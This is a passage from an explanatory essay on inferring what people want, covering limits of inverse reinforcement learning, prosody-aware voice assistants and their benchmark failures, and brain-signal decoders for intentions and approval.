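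Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. Given the best possible account of what Ruth wants and how she falls short of it, we could reverse every reward and also reverse the planner, so that it seeks low rewards instead of high ones. The new account would predict the same behaviour and be almost as simple, since it adds only a couple of minus signs.

The results about simplicity are less secure than the basic theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account of Ruth is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also conjecture that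 the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, and support this with informal arguments.

This is a real gap, but it is of little use to a builder, because ordinary programming languages can do all these operations in a few lines. Designing a special language in which the right answer came out shortest would require knowing the right answer. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length does not help either.

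### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

In an Alignment Forum post on why this matters for engineering, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle. He still considers it far from solved.

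If a system only has to do a task as well as Ruth does, it can copy her, and a more accurate model of her is always better. But Ruth may want help because she does some things badly. A perfect copy of her would visit the holiday site four times and book nothing. To do better, the system also needs a model of her errors. Christiano calls this model "the main affair", because a more accurate prediction of what Ruth will do doesn't show which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard.

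He doubts that anyone can write such a model down, because people are not simply rational agents who make random errors. A principled search for what the human brain is optimizing would most likely find something like reproductive success, which is not what Ruth means when she says she wants a week by the sea. Progress in cognitive science might only show that the question was badly defined.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. The evidence for driving is good. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. It is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. Christiano doesn't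 expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company. By the same reasoning, the approach is more likely to work for guessing which file Ruth wants her assistant to open than for guessing whether she should go on working late for another ten years.

One reader of the post suggested that when a preference is unclear, the system should protect the person's ability to decide for herself, even if that satisfies fewer of her preferences. This is sensible, but the system's builder has to add this rule, because Ruth's behaviour can't show that she would want it.

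### When beliefs and desires trade off

In everyday life, a person's behaviour can leave their desires unclear because they may have false beliefs. A man walking towards a closed café may want coffee and believe the café is open, or he may know it's closed and want the walk.

Suppose the effort of walking costs him 2 and staying at home is worth 0. He might be certain that the café is open and value the coffee at 5, think there is an even chance that it's open and value the coffee at 10, or have no interest in coffee and value the walk itself at 5. In each case, setting out is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to him. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, he sets out 95% of the time in all three cases, so seeing him leave the house gives no evidence about which is true.

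Experiments can help. If he learns from a text message that the café is closed, setting out is now worth −2 to him if he only wants coffee, and he goes 12% of the time. If he likes the walk, he still goes 95% of the time. To find out how much he values the coffee, the builder could show him that a café is open but choose one so far away that the walk is worth −8. Someone who values the coffee at 10 then goes 88% of the time, and someone who values it at 5 goes 5% of the time.

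These tests work only if the man reads the message, believes it and acts on it. If he walks to the café every morning out of habit, he will go anyway, and the builder will wrongly conclude that he likes the walk.

Rawat and Rust show that behaviour generally provides too little data to determine a person's desires. If a person can be in ten situations with three possible actions in each, a complete record of her behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers. Her rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much she discounts the future come to more than 300. Economists usually fill the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but the beliefs of the man outside the closed café did not.

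When researchers know what someone wants, they can work out what that person believes. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wanted only to win the game. The researchers could then use where the players aimed to estimate how likely each player thought he was to win with each kind of serve. The assumption is reasonable in professional tennis, but it would be wrong for Stampe's nervous player, who double-faults without wanting to.

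Even an observer who knows what an agent wants cannot always tell from its behaviour what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their assumptions favour the observer: the system always chooses what it expects to work best, its beliefs about its actions are correct in the setting where the observer watches it, and the observer can see how well each outcome scores.

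In one constructed example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It could hold either of two sets of beliefs about how the treatments and blood pressure affect the disease, and both match everything an observer has seen. The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one set of beliefs, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose for them.

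Bellot and colleagues find cases in which the observer can rule out some choices, especially when the new conditions were common in the old data. Watching the system in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the system pursues something other than the score the observer sees, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, he can infer nothing about its choices in new conditions. An observer of people is usually in that position, because nobody can see a score for how satisfied Ruth is.

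### Building in assumptions about error

The most direct response to the theorem is to assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Noisy rationality is one example, and the limited planning that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in their maze is another. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated their strength along with the person's preferences. A system that allows for procrastination could infer from Ruth's four visits to the holiday site that she wants a holiday but keeps putting it off, while one that doesn't might conclude that she likes looking at beaches.

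People must make such assumptions themselves, because they constantly judge each other's desires and mistakes and often agree. This is the best reason to think the approach can work, but the agreement is only partial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A builder who picks a model of error is therefore also picking whose judgment to follow.

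Economists often make the narrower assumption that they know the reward for one particular action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction in paid episodes. The researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth exactly zero, which let them separate readers' enjoyment of the current episode from their anticipation of the next ones. That assumption is plausible for a reading app, but assuming that going home is worth zero to Ruth would be badly wrong and would distort the estimated value of everything she does instead.

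A good fit to the data does not reveal such mistakes. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, a formula that fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Applied to Ruth, it implies that she presses the lift button because she likes pressing it, so it predicts that she will press it just as often after the lift breaks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when the assumed model of choice is wrong, the inferred reward function is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

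One precaution is to run the estimate under several plausible models of error and rely most on conclusions that hold under all of them. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. A builder who needs only one of those predictions doesn't have to determine what the person really wants.

### Learning concepts together with values

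Some apparent mistakes happen because people picture a situation differently from the observer. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

Their method estimates the person's reward function together with her construal, the simplified picture of the situation that she plans with. It does this by inverse planning over combinations of the two. This can handle the closed café, since a construal can include the belief that a door is open or locked.

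Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a system can do if it ignores construals. The limit grows with the difference between the person's picture and reality, and with γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. This factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. So a small difference can matter a lot when someone plans far ahead, though the actual loss may be well below the limit.

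They tested the method on simulated walkers in three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls had gaps that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't realize that the gaps were passable. She went to pink in one maze, where she could reach it without using a gap, and to yellow in the other two, where she thought pink was out of reach. From her two visits to yellow, a standard method that ignored construals inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink. One hundred people who watched the same routes gave answers much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

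Unlike the block-building study, this one had a known right answer, because the researchers had set the walkers' preferences themselves. But they also chose which misunderstandings were possible, and they included only one, that the walker might not know about the gaps. A real person could misunderstand her situation in many other ways. The method also assumes that she plans well given what she believes, so it still relies on a normative assumption, though a more realistic one.

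### Looking inside the head

When two explanations fit the same behaviour, the process that produces the behaviour might distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money.

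She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win, hoping to flatter him. In that case she is relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens. She does the same thing in both cases, though her desires are opposite. If an observer could see that her decision came from a calculation about the cards, he could conclude that she wanted the money. But he would first have to know that this part of the process represents the cards, and brain activity isn't labelled with what it represents.

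June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* proposes a way to supply the labels. The AI searches for the decision algorithm that best matches what the brain does. Each brain state has to correspond to a state of the algorithm, and when the brain changes state, the algorithm has to move to the corresponding state. The algorithm's beliefs and preferences then count as the person's. The proposal assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it, far beyond what any brain recording provides.

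Many algorithms could pass that test, so Ku adds criteria for choosing among them. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the best algorithm compresses the brain's workings well, has coherent probabilities, acts rationally on its own preferences and explains as much as possible. These criteria rule out the reading on which Ruth reliably chooses what she hates. They are also normative assumptions, because they favour readings on which people are fairly rational. Ku also separates a person's rational values from distortions such as bias and noise, using the person's own standards for deciding what to value. One commenter doubted that this distinction was clear, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste."

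A different objection, raised in the discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), is that desires are mostly about the outside world, and a brain by itself may not determine what they are about. A simple thermostat contains a metal spring that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. The thermostat keeps a room warm if the switch controls a heater and does the reverse if it controls an air conditioner, and nobody could tell which by examining the spring. Similarly, an AI that first met people with their pleasure centres wired to a machine might conclude that humans value certain brain states, whereas one that first met hunter-gatherers might conclude that they value nutritious food.

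Ku replied that simple systems like the thermostat refer only to their own sensations. A more complex mind can refer to things outside itself because it reasons about what causes its sensations. When Ruth plans a week by the sea, we can explain her reasoning better by taking her thoughts to be about an actual beach than about the sensation of warmth.

The objector accepted this but asked who would find it a better explanation. A being that could predict every particle in Ruth's brain would not need the idea that she wants anything. It would describe her in terms of desires only if instructed to, and the objector wanted those instructions to follow her own standards for what counts as a desire.

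## Estimating wishes from speech

Speech is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem about planners and rewards applies to it too. But if we assume people mostly say what they mean, one sentence can reveal more about a wish than a week of clicks. A spoken sentence provides three kinds of evidence: the words, what the speaker means by them in context, and the prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing and stress of the voice).

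Suppose Ruth's assistant finds her a week by the sea and she answers, "Fine, book it." The words alone are a request. The context shows what "it" refers to and how willing she is. If the assistant has just told her that the price has gone up, "fine" may be a concession. If the assistant has asked her four times, she may mainly want it to stop asking. The same words can also express a different wish depending on their prosody.

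| How she says it | What she probably wants |
|---|---|
| Quickly and brightly | The holiday |
| With stress on "book" | To buy it now, not just reserve it |
| With stress on "it" | This holiday and not the other one on the screen |
| Slowly and flatly | The holiday, or an end to the conversation |
| With a long, mocking "fine" | No booking at all |

### How a system processes a voice

The simplest design transcribes the recording and gives the transcript to a language model. All five versions of Ruth's answer then become the same three words. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) found that transcripts from Whisper, a common speech recogniser, left out 35 of 36 second voices in the background and 11 of 13 other sounds, such as alarms. Buyers should also be careful with products that report a caller's "sentiment", because some compute it from the transcript.

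A second design measures features of the sound, such as pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) and the length of syllables and pauses, and adds them to the transcript. In *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) tested how much of the meaning lost in transcription this restores. An actor recorded sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed, and models chose between two meanings, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 86% when it read the transcript with the stressed words correctly marked, and 83% when a program marked them from the audio. People who listened to the recordings scored 93%.

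A third design, which many current speech models use, gives the audio directly to the model. In principle this loses no information, but the best general-purpose audio model in the StressTest comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 78%, and several others were close to chance. Yosha and colleagues raised a small model's score from 53% to 86% by training it on about 17,000 synthetic clips.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) summarises two reasons researchers have proposed for why models neglect the voice. Most of these models began as text models and may have kept a preference for words. The audio encoder also loses vocal detail in its deeper layers, and the language model ignores some of what remains.

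### How much prosody adds to the words

In December 2025, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured how much a voice reveals that a transcript doesn't. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the meaning to guess, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, and X is either the text or the audio. H is entropy, as in the kitchen robot BALI's rule for asking questions. H(Y) is the uncertainty before reading or hearing the sentence, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit.

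To estimate the remaining uncertainty, Yadavalli and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on text and another on audio, and measured how much probability each gave to the right answers on new sentences. They then subtracted the text's information from the audio's. They attribute the difference to prosody, since most other parts of a recording, such as background noise, probably carry little information about these meanings.

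The sarcasm data were 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. The other sentences came from podcasts. Listeners had sorted some of them into ten emotion categories, and half of the rest were questions with the punctuation removed. The last column below gives the study's figures, and the figures in the other two are approximate, calculated from the ratios it reports.

| Meaning | Bits from text | Bits from audio | Bits the audio adds |
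|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | Under 0.05 | About 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Question or not | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The audio carries over ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as the text does, but only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence is a question, because English word order often marks questions in the text already.

The absolute amounts are modest. If the prior probability of sarcasm is 50%, the text leaves as much uncertainty as being 58% sure, and the audio leaves as much as being 77% sure. Sarcasm is also rarer in real speech than in a balanced dataset. If one in twenty of Ruth's requests is sarcastic, evidence that would raise a 50% probability of sarcasm to 77% raises it only from 5% to 15%.

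The comparison also favours the audio, because the classifiers received only one sentence at a time. Ruth's previous remark might reveal her sarcasm without any sound. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a stronger model might extract more information from the words.

### Inferring a speaker's state

In *EchoMind*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 speech models could infer a speaker's state from sound. They used 1,137 short scripts whose words gave no clue to the state, and produced most of them in three vocal styles. For example, a speaker says with a sigh that everything is all right at home and at school. The models transcribed the recordings, answered multiple-choice questions about the voice and what it implied, and then replied to the speaker.

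Most of the models transcribed the words well. The best model, GPT-4o-Audio, correctly answered 66% of the questions about the voice and 68% of those that required reasoning from both voice and words. The models had particular trouble with background sounds and with physical states such as breathlessness. They were also poor at working out what had just happened to the speaker and at choosing an empathetic reply.

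No model reached an average of 4 out of 5 for taking the speaker's voice into account in its replies. GPT-4o-Audio's score rose from 3.42 to 4.45 when the researchers described the voice to it in words, so much of its difficulty was in recognising the speaker's state. Three of the models did worse on recordings by two voice actors than on synthetic versions of the same scripts, which suggests that tests with synthetic speech overstate how well a system will do with real callers.

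These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are probably out of date. But other studies found the same reliance on words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), models that had to infer emotion from sound alone were right only 25 to 35% of the time. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unstaged mismatches between words and tone predict models' errors in three collections of recordings.

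### When tone should change what an assistant does

A system can recognise hesitation and still respond wrongly. In August 2026, *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues) tested this with 480 simulated shopping and booking conversations. Each simulated customer makes a request but does not at first mention three further needs. For example, a customer who asks for a cheap flight might also need it to be nonstop, and prefer a short journey and daytime travel. The assistant has 11 options to choose from, and can ask a question, recommend an option or confirm one. It succeeds if it ends with the option that fits best.

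In the first version, the customer objects that she would prefer to travel during the day. In the second, she only says "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. Her hesitation is a good reason to ask what she wants, though it doesn't reveal the answer. The table gives the average success of two audio models in the second version.

| What the assistant used | Success |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
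| Transcript and audio | 15.1% |
| Transcript and the model's own written note on whether the voice sounded settled | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct answer to that question | 40.5% |

Adding the audio to the transcript made almost no difference, although one of the models could tell a settled customer from an unsettled one 85% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model did much better when it first wrote down what the voice implied, then used the note and the transcript to choose an action. When the customer stated her objection in words, the success rate was around 50% with or without the audio.

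The typical error was to stop too early. Liu and colleagues also tested five text models, which settled on a worse option in 69.7% of conversations when given only the transcript. The rate fell to 26.7% when they also received a correct label for whether the customer was satisfied. In a smaller test, labelling every reply "unresolved" raised success from 35% to 53%, and correct labels raised it to 68%. Some of the benefit therefore came from general caution, but accurate information about the voice helped further.

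Both audio models were small and fairly old, and every customer was simulated. The study also did not test a model that wrote a similar note from the transcript alone, so part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning step.

Newer commercial systems have the same weakness. Bartelds and colleagues had four live voice systems recruit volunteers by phone. A caller said "Sign me up" in a plainly sarcastic voice, and every system enrolled the caller in all five runs. Three of the four could reliably identify the sarcasm when asked directly.

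Mangla ran a much larger test in September 2026, with 28 systems and 183 scenarios in which the words stayed the same but the right action depended on the sound. When the sound meant a protective step was needed, the systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time. They took an unnecessary protective step in 12% of ordinary calls. In one call, a customer responded to a warranty offer with a sarcastic "Oh absolutely, add that on". All four leading systems identified the sarcasm but still started the sign-up.

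When the leading systems detected panic, gasping or grief, they followed the speaker's words only 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as resignation and confusion. Ruth's flat "Fine, book it" is closer to these quieter states. Nearly all the clips used one synthetic voice, so these percentages may not hold for other speakers.

### An emotion is not a desire

de Seyssel and Dhekane (2025), in *Which Evaluation for Which Model?*, describe emotion recognition as a typical test of how well a model understands the way someone speaks. But even a perfect emotion label does not say what the person wants. An angry caller may want a refund, an apology or to be left alone. If people with each of these wishes are equally likely to sound angry, then by Bayes' rule the anger does nothing to distinguish between them. The estimator has to get that information from the words, the context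 or a question.

Acted and synthetic recordings make it harder to study how to estimate wishes from speech. An actor who sounds furious about a bill isn't really disputing one, so the recording can have a correct emotion label but no correct answer about what he wants. Podcasts contain more natural emotion, but listeners still label how the speaker sounds rather than what would satisfy the speaker.

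In Hear2Act, the assistants succeeded in 29% and 33% of conversations when they received general emotion labels from two existing classifiers, and in 40% when they used their own notes on whether the recommendation was settled. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because different models produced the labels and the notes. Still, a builder would probably do better to estimate what the decision depends on than to estimate an emotion and guess the rest.

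One of Mangla's calls shows how uncertain it can be to infer a desire from an emotion. A caller in debt sobs while offering forty dollars, all the money she has until Friday. She might want help, or she might want to pay and have one less thing to worry about. The benchmark counts switching her to a hardship review as correct, though Mangla acknowledges that a reader may dispute this.

It is safer to ask what a speaker wants than to assume it. In an example from *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), someone says angrily that the city is planning a shopping mall near their house. The model reply acknowledges that they are upset and asks what concerns them most, without assuming that they want to stop the mall.

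### Differences between speakers

The same prosody can mean different things in different people. Parkinson's disease often makes a voice quieter and flatter, so a system that treats flatness as reluctance could misread someone with the disease whenever they agree to something. Slurred speech might be a sign of an emergency in one caller and normal for another. A system can reduce such errors by comparing a person's voice with their usual voice instead of an average one, but this requires storing a record of their voice, which can also reveal facts about their health and identity.

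Yadavalli and colleagues studied only English and warn that their figures may not apply to tone languages, in which pitch helps distinguish words. They also cite research showing that the use of sarcasm varies between social groups, so the prior probability of sarcasm should vary even among speakers of the same language.

Systems can perceive some speakers better than others. Bartelds and colleagues played four systems synthetic voices with five different accents, reading about countries unrelated to those accents. The best system correctly identified the Indian accent in 13 of 15 runs and the Australian and French accents in 10 each, but the Nigerian accent in only 2 and the Mandarin accent in none. The other three systems mostly named the country in the text. The test used only one voice per accent and did not measure whether the systems misread anyone's wishes, but it is a good reason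 to test a system separately on each group of people who will use it.

A model can score equally well across groups of speakers without being useful. Zhou and colleagues found that a speaker's gender made little difference to models' scores. However, one of their reference replies addresses an elderly-sounding speaker who asks how to find missed calls as "honored elder". In some *ParaS2S* examples, the choice of gym clothes depends on whether the voice sounds male or female. A model could score well on such examples by inferring a wish from a stereotype.

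### What to do when tone and words conflict

Liu and colleagues recommend using tone as a reason to ask for clarification, but not to override what someone has explicitly said. This is a good default. Suppose Ruth's words and the context would make the assistant 90% confident that she wants the holiday. If people sound flat 20% of the time when they are willing and 60% when they are reluctant, her flat voice lowers that confidence to 75%. But if she is so tired that she would sound flat 60% of the time whether or not she wanted to go, it stays at 90%.

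At 75%, the assistant could reasonably reserve a room that she can cancel for free, but it should check before buying a non-refundable flight. "Shall I book it now or hold it until tomorrow?" is a good question because it lets her change her mind without explaining why she sounded the way she did. Saying "You sound unhappy about this" is more intrusive and may be wrong, and some laws restrict inferring emotions at work.

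In cases such as a caller whispering in fear or a child's voice placing a bet, the designer should write down in advance what the system must do. In Mangla's tests, adding a rule of the form "normally do this, but if the caller sounds like that, do this instead" raised the rate of correct actions by 17 percentage points in both models tested. On emotional calls that had lacked a rule, adding both a rule and a written description of the voice raised one model's success rate from 40% to 83%. The description came from the instructions used to create the audio, so a system that has to write its own would probably do worse.

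A general instruction to listen carefully is less reliable. When Bartelds and colleagues told one system to pay attention to how bank customers sounded, it referred three of five frightened callers for further checks, but also three of five calm ones. Designers should therefore test each sentence in several tones, including an ordinary one, and count unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones. The tests have to use audio, because if someone says "Fine, book it" sarcastically and the system makes the booking, the transcript looks like a success.

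## Estimating intentions and approval from brain signals

Ruth can put on a cheerful voice, or close the holiday site before her manager walks past, but she has much less control over her brain activity. Some people can't speak or move at all, so their desires can't be estimated from speech or behaviour. For both reasons, researchers have tried to infer intentions, approval and desires from brain recordings. They use a decoder, a model trained to turn recorded brain activity into words, intended actions or ratings. Decoders are good at identifying movements that people are making or about to make, but much worse at detecting whether they approve of what a machine is doing. Researchers have proposed ways to decode desires and values, but there are hardly any results.

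### What each method can record

Neurons produce electrical signals, and a few seconds after a group of them becomes active, more blood flows to that area. Every method below measures either the electrical signals or the change in blood flow.

| Method | What it records | Timing | Location | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Milliseconds | Poor | No |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the skull | Milliseconds | Moderate | No |
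| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, using infrared light | 5 to 7 seconds late | Better than EEG | No |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain, using magnetic resonance | Several seconds late | Millimetres | No |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Voltages, with no skull in the way | Milliseconds | A few millimetres at best | Yes |
| Electrodes in the brain | The firing of individual neurons | Milliseconds | Single neurons | Yes |

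Robert Long compares these methods by invasiveness, resolution and scale in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*. A brain-computer interface is a device that records brain activity and passes it to a computer. One reader suggested replacing "scale" with "coverage", because a device could record 100,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre and still miss the rest of the brain. Implants give the clearest signal, but only from the spot where the surgeon puts them.

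Cost and comfort matter as well. An MEG machine takes 1,000 measurements a second, but it fills a room, and according to TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts into words typed on a screen*, the slightest tilt of the head scrambles the signal. An fMRI scanner is expensive, and people can't work while inside one. Ruth could wear an fNIRS headband at her desk, or EEG sensors hidden in headphones. EEG averages the firing of huge numbers of neurons, so it is better at showing overall states. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* lists alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety. Ruth's assistant might therefore learn from a headset that she is tired, but not that she wants a week by the sea.

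### Intended movements

Nancy Smith was paralysed from the neck down in a car crash in 2008. Years later she joined a trial led by Richard Andersen at the California Institute of Technology, in which surgeons implanted electrodes in her brain. While she imagined playing an on-screen piano, a decoder learned which brain activity corresponded to each key. She could then play simple tunes. She said it felt as if "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it".

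Most of the roughly 90 people who have received such implants over two decades have had them in the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. Smith also had one in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. Andersen says the system could detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it. The interval is hard to measure exactly because only Smith could say when she began to try, but it fits her impression that the piano was playing itself.

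This is an intention in a narrow sense. The decoder picked one key from a short list, in a task Smith had already agreed to do. It could not have detected that she wanted to make music again, so she had to tell the researchers herself. No implant has detected a plan lasting hours, such as Ruth's intention to stay at her desk until ten.

Early detection also lets a system act before the person has finished deciding. In unpublished work, the implant company Synchron found an error signal just before users selected an on-screen option they didn't intend. Its chief executive, Tom Oxley, told Scientific American that the company must now decide what to do with the signal. Correcting the mistake automatically would be faster, but the device would be acting on the user's behalf without being asked. That seems harmless for a misplaced click, but less so for a message the user half wanted to send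 to their manager.

### Typed sentences from outside the skull

Researchers at Meta have tried to decode language production without surgery. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers with EEG or MEG. The volunteers read and memorised a short Spanish sentence, then typed it without seeing the result. A neural network called Brain2Qwerty predicted each key typed from half a second of signal. Another network revised these predictions using the rest of the sentence, and a simple language model then corrected them towards likely sequences of letters.

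Meta's brain-to-text AI got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG in the version of the study published in Nature Neuroscience, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* and The Next Web (2026). The 2025 preprint had reported 32% and 67%, with MEG error rates ranging from 19% for the best volunteer to 45% for the worst. With EEG, the output was rarely comprehensible.

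Brain2Qwerty seems to rely mainly on finger movements, and only a little, if at all, on what the sentence means. It tended to confuse keys that are close together on the keyboard. When Lévy and colleagues had an algorithm sort the network's internal representations into two groups, the groups were the left-hand keys and the right-hand keys.

When a volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", Brain2Qwerty produced "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"), the sentence the volunteer had meant to type. This is less like mind-reading than it looks, because the correction came from the system's language model, and a spellchecker with access to the keyboard might have done the same.

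For the second version, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for ten hours each. The decoder no longer needed the timing of each keystroke, and a large language model, adjusted to work with brain signals, now produced the final sentence. On average, 39% of words were wrong. For the best participant, half the sentences had at most one wrong word. Accuracy was still rising with the amount of data.

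| What produced the text | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| The brain decoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| The decoder and letter-sequence statistics | 43% | 26% |
| The decoder and a large language model | 39% | 31% |

The language model got more words right but more letters wrong, because it produces a fluent sentence even when the signal is poor. When one participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader can't tell that this sentence is wrong, as they could with a string of wrong letters. Builders should therefore display the decoder's confidence next to the text, or show the raw letters when confidence is low.

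Implants remain far ahead of Meta's system. They get under 2% of words wrong in typing, and they work in real time. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a man, T18, who types by attempting finger movements while a decoder estimates the character every 120 milliseconds. Meta's system does not yet run in real time, and it was trained on healthy people moving their fingers, which its intended patients can't do.

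Decoding words that people hear or read is harder still. The decoder in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* picked the right word from a vocabulary of 50 words 20% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The paper compares this with 39.5% for an electrode in the motor cortex, though that patient was producing words rather than hearing or reading them. It attributes the difficulty to noise, because averaging several responses to the same word quickly raises accuracy. Averaging is less practical for decoding thoughts, since people don't usually repeat the same thought many times. In November 2026, *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) was still using a benchmark in which the decoder ranks 50 candidate words and is given the time each word began.

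Even a perfect version of Brain2Qwerty would add little to what an assistant knows about its user's desires. If Ruth typed "I want to work late" in the scanner, the decoder would recover a sentence her keyboard had already recorded, and the assistant still wouldn't know whether she meant it.

### The fMRI language decoder

In 2023, Alexander Huth's team at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder designed to recover meaning rather than movement. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people, all members of the lab, each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The method resembles inverse planning. A model learned to predict how a person's brain would respond to given words. To decode new activity, the system generated candidate word sequences and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the recording.

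The decoder's output usually captured the gist but not the exact words. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It also roughly described silent films the participants watched, and its output was good enough to identify which of five short stories someone was imagining.

The team then tested whether the decoder would work on people who did not cooperate. A decoder trained on one person failed on another. When participants silently named animals or told themselves a different story while listening, the decoder could not recover what they were hearing.

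This is good evidence that someone who knows about the decoder can block it with effort. It is weaker evidence about someone who doesn't know about it, or who has to keep naming animals for an hour. The participants were also hiding a story the researchers had chosen to play to them, and nobody tested whether they could hide a wish.

The need to train a decoder on each person's own data helped protect privacy, but later work has weakened that protection. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) had people watch 70 minutes of silent films in the scanner. They compared each person's responses with those of two others who had seen the same films. This let them translate the person's brain activity into the others' patterns and reuse the decoders already trained on those two. The decoded text matched the story at 8.3 standard deviations above chance,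 compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data. Airhart (2025) reports that the improved decoder takes one hour to train instead of 16.

The new person still has to lie in a scanner and watch the films, and Scientific Frontline's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People with Aphasia* (2025) describes a tool for willing patients, not for people who resist. But Tang and Huth note that someone who agrees to watch silent films may not realize that the recordings can be used to decode language, so her consent may not cover everything the recordings can reveal.

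Whether a device decodes movement or meaning affects how much it can pick up by accident. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* argues that the brain's commands to the vocal tract are weak unless a person is deliberately trying to speak, so a decoder that reads them mostly picks up what she means to say. A decoder that reads meaning lacks this safeguard. The safeguard is imperfect, since *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports partly decoding silent counting from motor implants.

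### Turning an error response into a reward

An error-related potential is an EEG response that appears when a person notices an error, their own or a machine's. The response is automatic, so a system could learn whether someone approves of its actions without making her press a button. Researchers have been detecting these responses since the early 2000s. *Errare machinale est*, a review of this work, describes an experiment in which a decoder recognised them from single trials with 91% accuracy, averaged over seven people. Using the decoder to correct people's answers on the spot reduced errors for five of the seven.

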